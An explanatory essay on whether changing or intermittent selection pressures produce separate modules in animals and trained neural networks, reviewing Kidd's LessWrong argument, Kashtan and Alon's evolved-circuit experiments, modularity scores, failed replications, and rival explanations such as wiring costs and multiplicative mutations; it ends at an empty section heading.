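# Changing selection pressures and the evolution of separate subsystems in animals and trained agents

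## The argument and the terms it uses

An animal has to find food all its life, but it has to escape predators only when they are nearby, and it cannot feed while it hides. Biologists call such demands selection pressures, meaning features of the environment that make some designs outperform others. Training puts a similar pressure on an artificial neural network. A program repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score on an objective, and that objective can also change during training. Researchers in both evolutionary biology and machine learning have asked how a second pressure that comes and goes affects the internal organisation of the animal or network, which might develop a separate subsystem for each task or one subsystem that handles both.

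Ryan Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents* (2022), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, lists five processes by which evolution or training might produce a mind with several agent-like parts. His argument for separate subsystems, which uses the example of an animal dealing with food and predators, covers the fourth process in four sentences under the heading "Modularly varying goals favor specialized subagents". Modularly varying goals are objectives that change over time but keep reusing the same sub-problems. Kidd's animal fits this definition a little loosely, because its food problem is always present and only its predator problem comes and goes.

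### What the argument claims

Kidd supposes that the need for food is constant while predation is intermittent, and that avoiding predators competes with feeding for the animal's time and requires different cognitive machinery. He suggests that under these conditions the animal might acquire a separate subsystem for each drive. If it could hide and feed at once, it would have no conflict to manage, and if both tasks needed the same machinery, duplicating it would be wasteful.

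Kidd does not explain why the second pressure has to be intermittent, and there are arguments for and against this requirement. When that pressure is absent, selection keeps refining the animal's feeding, and if feeding and hiding share a circuit, those refinements can impair hiding. A separate hiding circuit would avoid this problem. But if selection does not act on a circuit for many generations, mutations can also degrade it, whether or not it is separate.

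Kidd expects separate subsystems only where they are "less training-expensive" than a single circuit that takes in the new goal, by which he means easier for local search to reach. Local search improves a design by making small changes to it. In evolution, mutation supplies the changes and selection keeps those that help. In gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, an algorithm repeatedly calculates which small adjustment to each of the network's parameters would reduce its error, then makes those adjustments. Neither process can plan a redesign, so the search may never reach the best design if it would have to pass through many worse ones first. Kidd calls evolution an "imperfect local search" and remarks that humans seem far from the ideal blueprint for passing on genes.

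An animal whose ancestors lived without predators might have a good circuit for following the smell of food. If predators then arrive, mutation and selection could rework that circuit until the animal weighs food against danger at every step, but many of the mutations along the way would disturb the food-finding it still depends on daily. Alternatively, the old circuit could stay as it is while a small new one evolves beside it and makes the animal freeze under a looming shadow. The animal would then need a switch to determine which circuit controls its body at a given moment. This design may also work less well than a perfect combined circuit. For instance, the animal might freeze at every shadow and starve. Kidd's claim is about which design evolution arrives at, so he could be right even if the combined circuit were better.

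Kidd's remaining claim is that a harmful mutation is less catastrophic to the animal if it upsets only the hiding subsystem or only the feeding subsystem than if it upsets both. This could be true whether or not separate subsystems evolve easily. It could help keep subsystems separate once they exist, whatever first separated them, and Kidd accordingly writes that selection might "reinforce" them.

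The claims about reachability and damage both depend on pleiotropy, the biological term for one gene or parameter affecting several functions. If feeding and hiding depend on the same genes, a mutation that improves hiding is likely to alter feeding too, usually for the worse, which slows the search. A mutation that breaks one function is also likely to break the other. Separate subsystems reduce pleiotropy between feeding and hiding, which reduces both problems. But the two claims need separate evidence, because a design could be easy to reach and still fragile.

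### How firmly Kidd holds it

Kidd describes the whole post as "rough thoughts", and he attached three open questions to this argument.

He leaves open whether modularly varying goals favour modular systems at all, which is a large concession because the argument assumes that they do. The concession was fair, because a selection pressure that comes and goes is evidently not enough by itself to increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports host–parasite simulations in which the pattern of gene activity that selection favoured alternated over time. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, or in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

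Kidd also asks whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of training examples, has a bias towards modular systems. Evolution and SGD are both local searches, but they choose their small changes differently, so a result about mutation may not apply to SGD.

The last question is whether specialised parts arise only when an animal meets its problems one after another. If so, the history of the search affects the design. But an environment that always contains both problems might produce specialised parts just as well, provided that the problems are "factorizable", meaning that they can be divided into pieces where knowing about one piece tells little about the other. In that case, specialised parts would arise because food and predators are largely separate problems, and predators would not need to come and go.

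A reader's comment under Kidd's post offers a toy problem in which one can adjust how separable a task is. A network receives equally many numbers from two bell curves, A and B, and has to find the median of the whole collection. If curve A lies far below curve B, one part of the network can find the largest number from A, another can find the smallest from B, and a last step can take the midpoint. As the curves move together, the answer depends on more comparisons between numbers from A and numbers from B. Once the curves coincide, there is no longer an obvious way to divide the task. An experimenter could train networks at each setting and see whether separate parts appear only when the curves are far apart. Feeding and hiding are presumably only partly separable, because the best feeding ground may also be the most dangerous place.

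Kidd wrote the post as a contribution to the search for selection theorems that John Wentworth began. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Coherence theorems, for example, show that any strategy that no other strategy beats across the board is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are.

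Kidd offers no proof of this kind, and the argument is better read as a conjecture about what such a theorem might establish. Callum McDougall and colleagues (2022) had already begun to work on the general problem of what selects for modules. Wentworth mentored the project, which they described in the sequence *Selection Theorems: Modularity*.

### What counts as a module

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. In the case of Kidd's animal, "subsystem" means a module that does one job, such as finding food. Biologists have used "module" in many different ways, which *Varieties of Modules* (Winther, 2001) sorts. Structural modules are parts of the body at a given time, such as individual bones. Developmental modules are parts that take shape and change as the embryo grows, and physiological modules are parts identified by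 their activity, as the liver is by its chemistry.

Winther distinguished all of these from functional roles, meaning the advantages that parts confer. An insect's compound eye and a vertebrate's camera eye have the same role, but they are different structures that focus and adjust to light in different ways. Similar genes nonetheless regulate their development. So the number of modules depends on which kind one counts, and a single module may have several roles or none.

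Winther's criteria for recognising a module include strong links inside it, weak links to other modules, and a genetic basis largely its own. He reports a proposal by the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg that modules stay loosely linked because few genes have pleiotropic effects across them. Winther treats his criteria as practical guides, none of which is strictly necessary.

Philosophers of psychology use the word "module" differently again. Their debate goes back to Jerry Fodor's 1983 book, and evolutionary psychologists have since adopted a looser notion of module than Fodor's while arguing that more of the mind is modular than he allowed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Kidd's argument requires only the weaker idea that links are strong within modules and weak between them.

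The most troublesome distinction is between modular wiring and modular function. Wiring is modular when the connections fall into clusters, and function is modular when each cluster does a recognisable job that would survive damage to the others. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) warns against inferring one from the other. It concludes that clusters in the map of which proteins bind to which may be a by-product of other evolutionary processes, with no function of their own. It accepts that cells organise their functions in modules, but leaves open whether selection favoured that organisation.

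Kidd's argument needs one module for dealing with food and another for dealing with predators, and even modules with clear jobs may not divide that way. Suppose an animal's brain had one module for sight and one for smell. It would be modular by any measure, but a change in the danger from predators would require changes to both modules, since the animal uses both senses to feed and to flee. Altenberg (2005) argues more generally that the advantages biologists credit to modularity come from an alignment between the ways a design can vary and the directions of selection. Modules may make that alignment easier to achieve, but they do not guarantee it.

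### How researchers score modularity

Most experiments on this subject report modularity as a number. The usual starting point is a score called Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). For any network and a proposed division of its nodes into groups, Q is the fraction of links that fall inside the groups minus the fraction expected there if the links were random. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) explains that the random network keeps each node's number of links and shuffles only where they go, so that the comparison is fair to nodes with many links.

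Written group by group, in the form that appears in *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013), the score is

Q = sum over groups of [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

Here M is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the number of links at each of the group's nodes. The squared term is the fraction of links expected to fall inside the group by chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2M ends, and d of them are in the group. If the ends paired off at random, the chance that both ends of a link landed in the group would be roughly (d/2M)².

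Take two triangles and join them by one link. The network has 7 links, 3 inside each triangle and 1 between them. Each triangle holds 7 of the 14 link ends, which is half, so the random expectation for each is 1/4. With the triangles as the groups,

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

A bad division of the same network gives a lower Q. If the two nodes at the ends of the joining link swap groups, only one link remains inside each group, and Q falls to 2 × (1/7 − 1/4), or about −0.21. Putting the whole network in one group gives a Q of exactly 0. Researchers therefore search through many divisions and report the highest Q they find.

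The raw score is a poor guide for comparing networks. Removing the joining link separates the two triangles completely but raises Q only to 0.5. Three separate triangles score 0.67, though they are no more separate than two. In general, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* notes, a perfectly modular network with equal modules scores 1 minus 1 divided by the number of modules. A search for the best division will find some accidental clustering even in random networks, and *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the resulting scores can be very high. The same paper mentions a rule of thumb that values of about 0.3 to 0.4 indicate well-defined groups, but advises caution because the best attainable Q usually grows with the size of the network.

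Normalised modularity, written Qm, corrects for both problems:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of comparable networks with random wiring, and Qmax is the highest Q a comparable network could have. A network no more modular than chance scores near 0, a less modular one scores below 0, and the most modular network possible scores 1. If "comparable" means having the same number of links at each node, with no pair of nodes linked twice, the joined triangles score 1, because no such rewiring exceeds their Q of 0.36. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used Qm in the 2005 simulations that made modularly varying goals well known.

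Q and Qm both depend only on wiring. In a neural network, two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a unit that never becomes active still adds its links to the count. To find out whether a cluster handles feeding, an experimenter has to disable it and see whether feeding fails while hiding still works.

### Where researchers disagree

Kidd's argument builds on the view that changing goals produce modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) defend this view with a mathematical model in which goals that change but share sub-problems lead quickly to modular structure. Other researchers propose different causes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) obtained modules in simulated evolution by penalizing connections. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness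 and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the outcome depends on how mutations alter the strength of a connection. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argue that modules are a by-product of selection for new patterns of gene activity in particular parts of the body or particular conditions. If modules arise mainly from causes like these, an animal may have separate subsystems that owe little to its predators coming and going. The view most opposed to Kidd's is that feeding and hiding should not be separate at all, because a hungry animal under cover has to weigh its hunger against the danger outside, and shared machinery that does the weighing will serve it better than two subsystems that take turns.

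## The case that changing goals produce modules

Organisms are modular at many scales. The heart and the liver are separate organs with different jobs. Biologists can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping one receptor circuit for another. John Wentworth collects examples like these in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), a post based on a chapter of a textbook by Uri Alon. Biologists largely agree that organisms are modular but still argue about the cause. In *The road to modularity* (2007), Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud wrote that the main open problem is whether modules come from natural selection or from biased mechanisms of mutation.

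Simulated evolution makes the pattern puzzling because it usually doesn't produce modules, even though it imitates natural selection closely enough that one might expect them. In a genetic algorithm, a program starts with a population of random designs, scores each one on a task, and copies the best scorers with small random changes to make the next generation. The resulting networks typically have connections running everywhere, and no part does a recognisable job of its own.

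A genetic algorithm usually works towards a single goal, while the demands on an organism change. Hod Lipson, Jordan Pollack and Nam Suh suggested in 2002 that changing environments favour modular designs. Kashtan and Alon tested a version of this idea in their 2005 paper, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, using modularly varying goals.

### Evolving logic circuits

Kashtan and Alon first evolved simulated circuits that consisted entirely of NAND gates. A NAND gate receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Enough of these gates, suitably connected, can compute any logical function. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and the fixed goal was to compute

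(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so the circuit should output 1 when X differs from Y and Z differs from W. In the varying condition, Kashtan and Alon switched the AND to an OR, or back, every 20 generations. Both versions require the same two comparisons and differ only in how the circuit should combine the results.

With the fixed goal, 36 of 50 runs found a perfect circuit, in about 9,000 generations. These circuits typically had 10 gates and a normalised modularity (Qm) of 0.12, only slightly above that of random wiring. With the varying goal, all 50 runs succeeded, in about 1,400 generations. The circuits had 11 gates and a Qm of 0.54, roughly halfway up the scale.

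The speed is surprising because the varying task looks harder. The goal changed about 70 times in those 1,400 generations. Each time, a circuit that was perfect for the old goal gave the wrong answer on half of the 16 possible inputs. But the modular circuits recovered in about five generations by changing two connections.

Moving two connections can be enough to switch a circuit from one goal to the other. Four NAND gates can compute the result of the first comparison, A, from X and Y, and another four can compute the result of the second, B, from Z and W. Three more gates combine A and B, bringing the total to 11. Two of these three each receive both A and B, and the third receives their outputs, so together they compute A AND B. If one of the first two instead receives A twice and the other receives B twice, the same three gates compute A OR B. In a tangled circuit, by contrast, a single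 gate may contribute to both comparisons and to the final step, so a change that corrects some answers is likely to spoil others.

When the goal never changes, a circuit gains nothing from being easy to rewire. A tidy circuit for the AND goal alone needs 10 gates, since the final step takes only two. The tangled circuits that evolved under the fixed goal were typically the same size, so tangling did not save any gates. Presumably, many more tangled circuits than tidy ones give the right answers, so an unguided search is more likely to find a tangled one.

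Kashtan and Alon suggest that, over many swaps between goals, the population moves to a region of the space of possible networks where a network that is excellent for one goal is only a few changes away from one that is excellent for the other. The networks in that region seem to be modular. Kashtan and colleagues later measured the speed-up on harder goals and formulated the idea mathematically.

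### The retina task

The second experiment used neural networks and a task slightly closer to perception. Each network received a picture of eight black or white pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns in the right half as a right object. The fixed goal was to report whether both objects were present. In the varying condition, the goal alternated between this and reporting whether at least one object was present.

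Networks with the fixed goal took about 21,000 generations and reached a Qm of 0.15, while those with the varying goal took about 2,800 and reached 0.35. In the modular networks, one group of units dealt with each half of the picture, and a small final part combined their results. When the goal changed, only this final part had to change.

The retina result is weaker than the circuit result on modularity, although the speed-up is slightly larger. A Qm of 0.35 is only about a third of the way from random wiring to the maximum. It is still more than twice the fixed-goal score, and the networks divided into parts that matched the parts of the task.

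Both experiments used tasks that divide cleanly into subproblems. In the circuits, X and Y affect the answer only through A, and in the retina task nothing in the left half of the picture helps to identify an object in the right half. Feeding and hiding are harder to separate, so the experiments show what changing goals can do under favourable conditions.

### What kind of change is needed

Kashtan and Alon also switched between randomly chosen goals that had no particular sub-problems in common, and the circuits did not become modular. This fits Altenberg's argument that modules are useful only when the ways a design can vary line up with the directions of selection. If each new goal requires different changes throughout the circuit, keeping the parts separate does not make those changes easier.

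*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of this research, reports that random switching also sped up evolution in the 2005 experiments, though by less than modularly varying goals did. In later work from the same group, it did so only some of the time. One possible reason for the speed-ups is that any change of goal can dislodge a population from a mediocre design that no small change would improve. Faster evolution is therefore poor evidence of modularity, and the argument depends on the Qm scores alone.

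In another test, Kashtan and Alon held the goal fixed after circuits had become modular. If selection favoured small circuits even slightly, the modularity decayed within tens of generations. The worked example above suggests why. Its eleventh gate makes the circuit easy to switch, but a circuit that only has to compute AND doesn't need it. Once the goal stops changing, selection for small size can remove such spare parts, and selection no longer acts against connections between the halves.

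This makes it harder to explain lasting subsystems by changes in the distant past. If the result carried over to animals, a population that lived for a long time on an island without predators might keep its hiding behaviour for a while but lose the separation between hiding and feeding. However, the figure of tens of generations comes from circuits with about a dozen gates. An animal's brain develops from many genes that also have many other effects, and mutations that merge two circuits may be rarer.

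The networks' modules handled the sub-problems that both goals shared, rather than one module handling the AND goal and another the OR goal. The part that changed was a small combining step at the end. Kidd's animal, by contrast, has one constant problem and one that comes and goes. A closer imitation would alternate between a goal that required only X XOR Y and a goal that required both comparisons. The Z and W part of the circuit would then be useless for long stretches, during which mutations could degrade it. In the AND and OR experiments, both comparisons always mattered, so selection maintained both.

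### Applying the result to organisms

Wentworth argues in *Evolution of Modularity* that an organism's modules match the parts of its environment that vary independently. When a species moves to a new habitat, its food may change while the air it breathes stays the same, or it may have to move differently while its food stays the same. Separate systems for digestion, breathing and movement would allow each to adapt without disturbing the others. Bacterial species likewise differ in the chemicals they follow and in their needs for speed and energy, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement.

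His contrasting example is the ribosome, which assembles proteins inside a cell. Its task hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. This is what one would expect if changing demands cause modularity.

Wentworth says he has seen no quantitative evidence that the environments of real organisms vary in this way, and these examples cannot provide it. A ribosome differs from a digestive tract in many respects besides how much its task varies, such as being far smaller and having parts that must fit together closely to work at all. A fairer test would compare similar systems whose tasks have varied by different amounts, such as the same sensory circuit in related species from stable and unstable habitats.

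Wentworth's version of the argument also differs from Kidd's. In Wentworth's examples, each demand is always present, but its details change from one habitat to the next. An animal must always digest something, for example, but its food changes. Kidd relies instead on a demand that appears and disappears. The 2005 experiments are closer to Wentworth's version, since both comparisons were always necessary and only the rule for combining them changed.

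### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Callum McDougall and colleagues tried to reproduce the retina result in 2022, in a project for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Their sequence *Selection Theorems: Modularity* describes the attempt. They first defined a modular change, because the papers they found had relied on intuition. By their definition, a switch between two goals is modular if some network that does well on one goal differs from some network that does well on the other only inside a single module. In the circuit example, that module is the final group of three gates.

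The team accepted a reader's objection to this definition. A large network can often do a task with a tenth of its parameters. One could then change that tenth completely and leave the idle nine tenths alone, so almost any pair of goals would count as modular. A better definition would require the unchanged part to help perform the task.

They expected varying goals to produce modules because modules can reduce the number of parameters that evolution has to search after the goal changes. If all the necessary changes lie inside a module that holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has only a tenth as many dimensions, whereas in a network without modules the changes could involve any of the parameters.

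The networks they evolved were not modular under the fixed goal, as expected, but they were no more modular when the goal alternated between "and" and "or". The result stayed the same when the team varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selecting parents.

They described the replication as having "mostly failed", but noted that they had tested only the neural networks, not the logic circuits, and had used a simpler method than the original for choosing which networks reproduced. Kashtan and Alon had divided their networks among several separate populations, or "islands", and copied the 50 best networks from each island to the others every 10 generations. The team doubted that such details should matter, since an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology ought to survive a change in the selection procedure. That is reasonable if the aim is to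 explain biology, but the difference could still explain the failure. Separate islands are a common way of preserving variety, and a population that loses its variety too early can get stuck on tangled designs.

The team's own explanation was that evolution might tune a network to one particular change of goal. Modular networks adapt quickly to many changes that leave the sub-problems intact, but a non-modular network may adapt even more quickly to the single change from "and" to "or". If the experimenter makes that change hundreds of times, evolution may find such a network. The modular design would then be better only for changes that the population had not met before.

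They took some support for this from Clune and colleagues, who had evolved modular networks on the same retina task by penalising connections. When the goal changed once, these networks adapted faster than non-modular ones. Evolution could not have tuned them to that change, because it had not happened before.

This explanation accounts for the team's result, but it makes Kashtan and Alon's original result harder to explain. They also repeated a single switch many times, and they got modular networks. Some other difference must therefore have allowed specialists to evolve in the team's set-up but not in Kashtan and Alon's. The team acknowledged a simpler possibility, that their version of evolution could not find modular solutions at all. Measuring how quickly the tangled networks recover after each switch could distinguish the two explanations. Specialists should recover within a few generations,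 while networks that had merely failed to become modular should recover slowly.

To fix this, they proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals built from the same sub-problems, and never showing the network the same goal twice. They called this randomly sampled modularly varying goals. No network could then prepare for a particular switch, and only designs that handled the shared sub-problems separately would adapt quickly every time. The team recognised that evolution might fail to make progress under constant change. They also proposed versions of the test for networks trained by gradient descent.

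Animals probably face conditions closer to this proposal than to the original experiment. The threat from predators does not recur in exactly the same form, and a population adapted to one predator may next meet another that hunts differently. If the team's explanation is right, this variety should make separate subsystems more likely in nature than in a simulation that alternates between two goals.

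Other work on the retina task supports the finding that fixed goals produce non-modular networks. McDougall's team and Clune's group both reproduced it, and *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) describes it as the usual outcome, even though the network would benefit from dividing the task. The effect of varying goals is less certain, but one good independent result supports it. Clune's group also ran the task with alternating goals, and at their most modular, the resulting networks were roughly as modular as those evolved under a connection cost with a fixed goal. Combining alternating goals with a connection cost produced higher modularity than either did alone. Clune's group was arguing that connection costs were the main cause, so it had little reason to favor the rival explanation.

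The logic circuit experiment gave the larger effect but has had less independent scrutiny. In June 2022 the team invited other researchers to repeat it, and said that Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it. The offer was useful because Kashtan and Alon's supplementary material was no longer at its published address by May 2022, according to William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming. No independent replication of the circuit experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. On the present evidence, modularly varying goals can produce modular networks, but whether they do depends on details of the simulation that nobody has yet identified.

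### Animals can sense which problem they face

Even a perfect replication of these experiments would not match an animal's situation. Kashtan and Alon changed the goal across generations and gave the circuits no signal of which goal was current. Only a circuit's descendants could adapt to a new goal. An animal may meet food and a predator within the same hour, and it can usually see or smell which of them is there.

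A commenter under the AI Safety Camp team's post made this objection using the example of an imaginary microorganism that lives in the soil for about a week. Some are born in winter and some in summer, and the two seasons call for different behaviour. Evolution could rework the genome every time the season changed. The commenter thought the organism would more naturally evolve a "season sensor" that triggers the right behaviour, and saw no strong reason to expect modules from an experiment that allowed only this kind of repeated genetic change.

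Some real bacteria do have such a sensor. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, can detect that the days are getting shorter and prepare for cold. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which the bacteria switched on seasonal genes, including some that alter the composition of their cell membranes. Flick's *Researchers Discover the Evolution of Seasonal Anticipation in Cyanobacteria* reports that their generation time is only five to six hours. A three-month season would therefore last roughly 400 generations, so almost every cell lives and divides within a single season. In this respect the cyanobacteria resemble Kashtan and Alon's circuits, which faced one goal for 20 generations at a time. But day length gives the bacteria a cue to the coming season, and they evolved to use it.

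A cue that shows which goal applies can turn changing goals into a single fixed goal. Suppose the circuits in the experiment had a fifth input, C, which was 0 while the goal was AND and 1 while it was OR. A circuit could then satisfy both goals by outputting 1 whenever at least two of A, B and C were 1. It would not have to adapt after a swap, so being easy to rewire would be no advantage. Kashtan and Alon mostly got tangled circuits with fixed goals, and the same could happen here. An animal that can always tell whether a predator is near is in a similar position, since "hide if there is a predator, otherwise feed" is one fixed rule.

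The team replied that the soil organism was not directly a case of modularly varying goals, but that nearly the same process could apply to it, citing Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's work on gene activity. An organism with a season sensor needs one pattern of gene activity for winter and another for summer. The two patterns can share most of their active genes and differ only in one group that the sensor switches on or off. In the original experiment, evolution has to adjust the changeable part after every swap, whereas the soil organism has already evolved both settings and the cue selects between them.

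This reply is plausible, but it changes the argument for separate subsystems. Kashtan and Alon's explanation depends on the advantage of adapting quickly over generations, which does not apply once an organism can switch by itself. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation depends on selection for several patterns of activity in the same organism, and it does not require the environment to change. If their explanation is right for Kidd's animal, the animal's need for two different responses would matter much more than the fact that its predators come and go.

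Natural populations also change genetically with the seasons. In Wisconsin's Lake Mendota, where ice covers the water in winter and algae cover it in summer, strains of the same bacterial species replace one another as conditions change, according to UT Austin's *Some Bacteria Evolve Like Clockwork With the Seasons*. Robin Rohwer, who led the research, found hundreds of examples. Each season favours different strains, much as each goal favoured different circuits in the simulations.

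Fruit flies adapt to the seasons both by evolving and by responding directly to the cold. The University of Maryland's *Fall flies and spring flies* describes how researchers sequenced wild flies from spring and autumn and found many genetic variants whose frequency rises and falls with the seasons. Nautilus' *How Fruit Flies Tell What Time of Year It Is* reports that low temperatures also cause individual flies to produce a different version of a component of their body clock, which changes their activity and reproduction. Flies therefore keep evolving with the seasons even though they can sense the cold. This research shows that goals vary across generations in nature, but not that the variation produces modules, because none of it measured whether the flies or the bacteria became more modular.

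Kashtan and Alon's explanation could still apply to changes that an animal's existing senses and responses do not cover. Suppose a population has adapted to a predator that hunts by sight, and a new predator arrives that hunts by smell. Keeping still in the shade no longer works, and seeing the predator does not trigger a response that does. The population has to evolve a new way of hiding while still finding food as before. If this happens repeatedly, lineages in which mutations can alter hiding without disturbing feeding should recover sooner each time. The slow turnover of predators and their hunting methods over many generations would then favour separate subsystems, and an individual animal's daily encounters with danger would contribute little.

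## The case that modules come from wiring costs, mutation or growth

Several researchers have obtained modules in simulations whose goal never changes, and they propose different causes.

### Wiring costs

Animals use energy to grow and maintain nerve fibres and to send signals along them, and long fibres also delay the signals. Clune and colleagues credit the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, writing in 1899, with the idea that pressure to save wiring could produce modules as a side effect. If a task divides into parts, the connections within each part are necessary, but most connections between parts are not. An animal that loses the unnecessary connections performs as well as before with less wiring to grow and maintain, and the remaining connections form clusters.

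Clune's team tested this on Kashtan and Alon's retina task, keeping the goal fixed. In one condition, selection rewarded accuracy alone. In the other, it also penalised the total squared length of the connections. This penalty was weak because it counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with a population of 1,000 networks.

The median modularity score, Q, was 0.18 with selection for accuracy alone and 0.42 with the penalty. These raw scores aren't comparable with Kashtan and Alon's normalised ones. The team also split each network in two at its best division to check whether the clusters matched the task. The left and right inputs fell on opposite sides in 56% of the penalised runs and in none of the others. In 39% of the penalised runs, one unit computed the left-hand answer perfectly and another did the same for the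 right-hand answer. No network selected for accuracy alone had such a pair.

Although the penalty was an additional demand, it also made the networks more accurate. Median accuracy was 100% with the penalty and 98% without it. In a follow-up, collecting 50 perfect networks took 110 runs with the penalty and 320 without it, success rates of about 45% and 16%. A separate search for the best network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity suggests a reason. Perfect networks exist at every level of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not move a population away from tangled ones. The perfect networks with the lowest wiring cost are modular, however, and the penalty pushes the population towards them. Penalised networks also have fewer connections for evolution to tune.

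The result held when the penalty counted connections regardless of length, and when the team shuffled the positions of the inputs. Replacing the penalty with a random second score did not have the same effect. After reading a preprint, another group found that connection costs also produced modules in evolved layouts for computer chips. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes that work as confirming that a heavier weight on cost gives more modular networks. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that a connection cost also led to modules nested within larger modules. Without the cost, these did not evolve even when the task had that structure.

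One control experiment counts against using connection costs to explain Kidd's animal. Clune and colleagues gave networks a task with no separable parts, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection penalty still raised modularity, though to a lower level than on the retina task. A brain could therefore have modular wiring because selection penalizes wiring, without having separate modules for feeding and hiding.

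Connection costs can produce modularity without a changing goal, but they also combine well with one. In the experiments with alternating goals, the connection penalty mattered most when the goal changed slowly, because slow alternation produced much less modularity by itself, while the penalty acted in every generation. This could matter in nature, because the team doubts that environments change often enough, and in a modular enough way, for changing goals to be the main cause of modularity.

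It is uncertain how widely the explanation applies. The best evidence that organisms economise on connections comes from nervous systems and blood vessels. For networks of genes or proteins, the team could only suggest possible costs, such as the limited surface a protein has for binding its partners. But an animal's feeding and hiding depend largely on its brain, where the evidence for wiring costs is good.

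### Mutations that multiply

Friedlander and colleagues changed how a mutation alters a connection's strength, without changing the goal or the cost of connections. Most simulations add a random number to the strength, but the team argued that real mutations come closer to multiplying the strength by a random number. A mutation in DNA typically changes the energy with which two molecules bind. These changes in energy roughly add up, and because binding strength depends exponentially on energy, their effects on strength multiply.

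Adding and multiplying mutations differ most in their effect on weak connections. In the team's main simulations, an adding mutation typically shifted a connection by about 0.05, so a connection with a strength of 0.01 would soon drift away from zero. A multiplying mutation typically scaled a connection by a factor between 0.73 and 1.27. That would leave the same weak connection between 0.0073 and 0.0127, but it would move a connection of strength 1 by as much as 0.27. Under multiplication, therefore, connections that come close to zero tend to stay there, while strong ones can still change freely.

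The simplest simulation had two connections whose strengths had to sum to 1, so any pair such as 0.3 and 0.7 was a solution. When mutations added a number to a connection's strength, the population spread out along the whole range of solutions. When they multiplied the strength by a number instead, the population gathered where one connection was close to 0 and the other close to 1.

The team then used a model with two layers of connections, in which signals act on regulators and regulators act on genes. The goal was modular, meaning that each signal had to affect its own gene and no other. A network can achieve this by keeping the signals apart throughout, or by mixing them and then undoing the mixing. With two signals, for instance, the first layer could send their sum to one regulator and their difference to the other, and the second layer could recover both signals. Infinitely many mixed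 solutions exist, and they vastly outnumber the separate ones.

Populations reached the goal with either kind of mutation. Additive mutations produced networks that mixed the signals, while multiplicative mutations produced networks that kept each signal on its own path. If the goal itself was not modular, multiplicative mutations still removed as many connections as the goal allowed, but the remaining connections did not form separate modules. On this account, feeding and hiding would separate to the extent that they are separate problems, whether or not predators come and go. The answer to Kidd's question about "factorizable" environments would then be the environment's structure rather than its history.

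Mutations that multiply connection strengths failed to produce modules when selection was too strict, because the population could not escape mixed solutions. Mutations that add to connection strengths could also remove connections if the simulation ruled out negative strengths, but biological networks need these to represent inhibition. The team could not think of a laboratory experiment to compare the two rules in organisms, since real mutations are inherently multiplicative.

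Clune and colleagues tried a different mutational bias, making mutations that removed a connection ten times as likely as mutations that added one, but the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. The two findings are compatible because every connection in Clune's networks had a strength of −2, −1, 1 or 2. None could become trapped near zero, and a mutation could restore a lost connection at full strength.

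### Whether regularisation causes modularity

Programmers often train neural networks with a penalty on the strength of the connections, which is called regularisation. Whether regularisation causes modularity, as the work on wiring costs might suggest, depends on the type of penalty. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the strengths, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values.

If the two-signal network keeps the signals separate, each layer needs two connections of strength 1. If it mixes them into a sum and a difference, each layer can use four connections with a size of about 0.71. The squares add up to 2 per layer in both cases, so an L2 penalty favours neither design. The absolute sizes add up to 2 for the separate design and 2.83 for the mixed one, so an L1 penalty favours separation. A penalty on the number of connections favours separation more strongly, because the separate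 design has two per layer and the mixed one has four.

A penalty on the squared size of each network's connections also failed to produce modules by itself in the mathematical model that Kashtan's group published in 2009. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, constant goals still led to non-modular structures in that model.

The early evidence from networks that learn is mixed too. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan reported in 1992 that a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular. According to Clune and colleagues, John Bullinaria could not reproduce this in 2001 with other learning algorithms.

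Dropout, another form of regularisation, switches off random units during training. This might discourage connections because each becomes less reliable, or encourage them because a unit with several sources can still work if it loses one. We therefore can't assume that regularisation in general causes modularity, although penalties that eliminate connections plausibly do.

### Several responses from one set of genes

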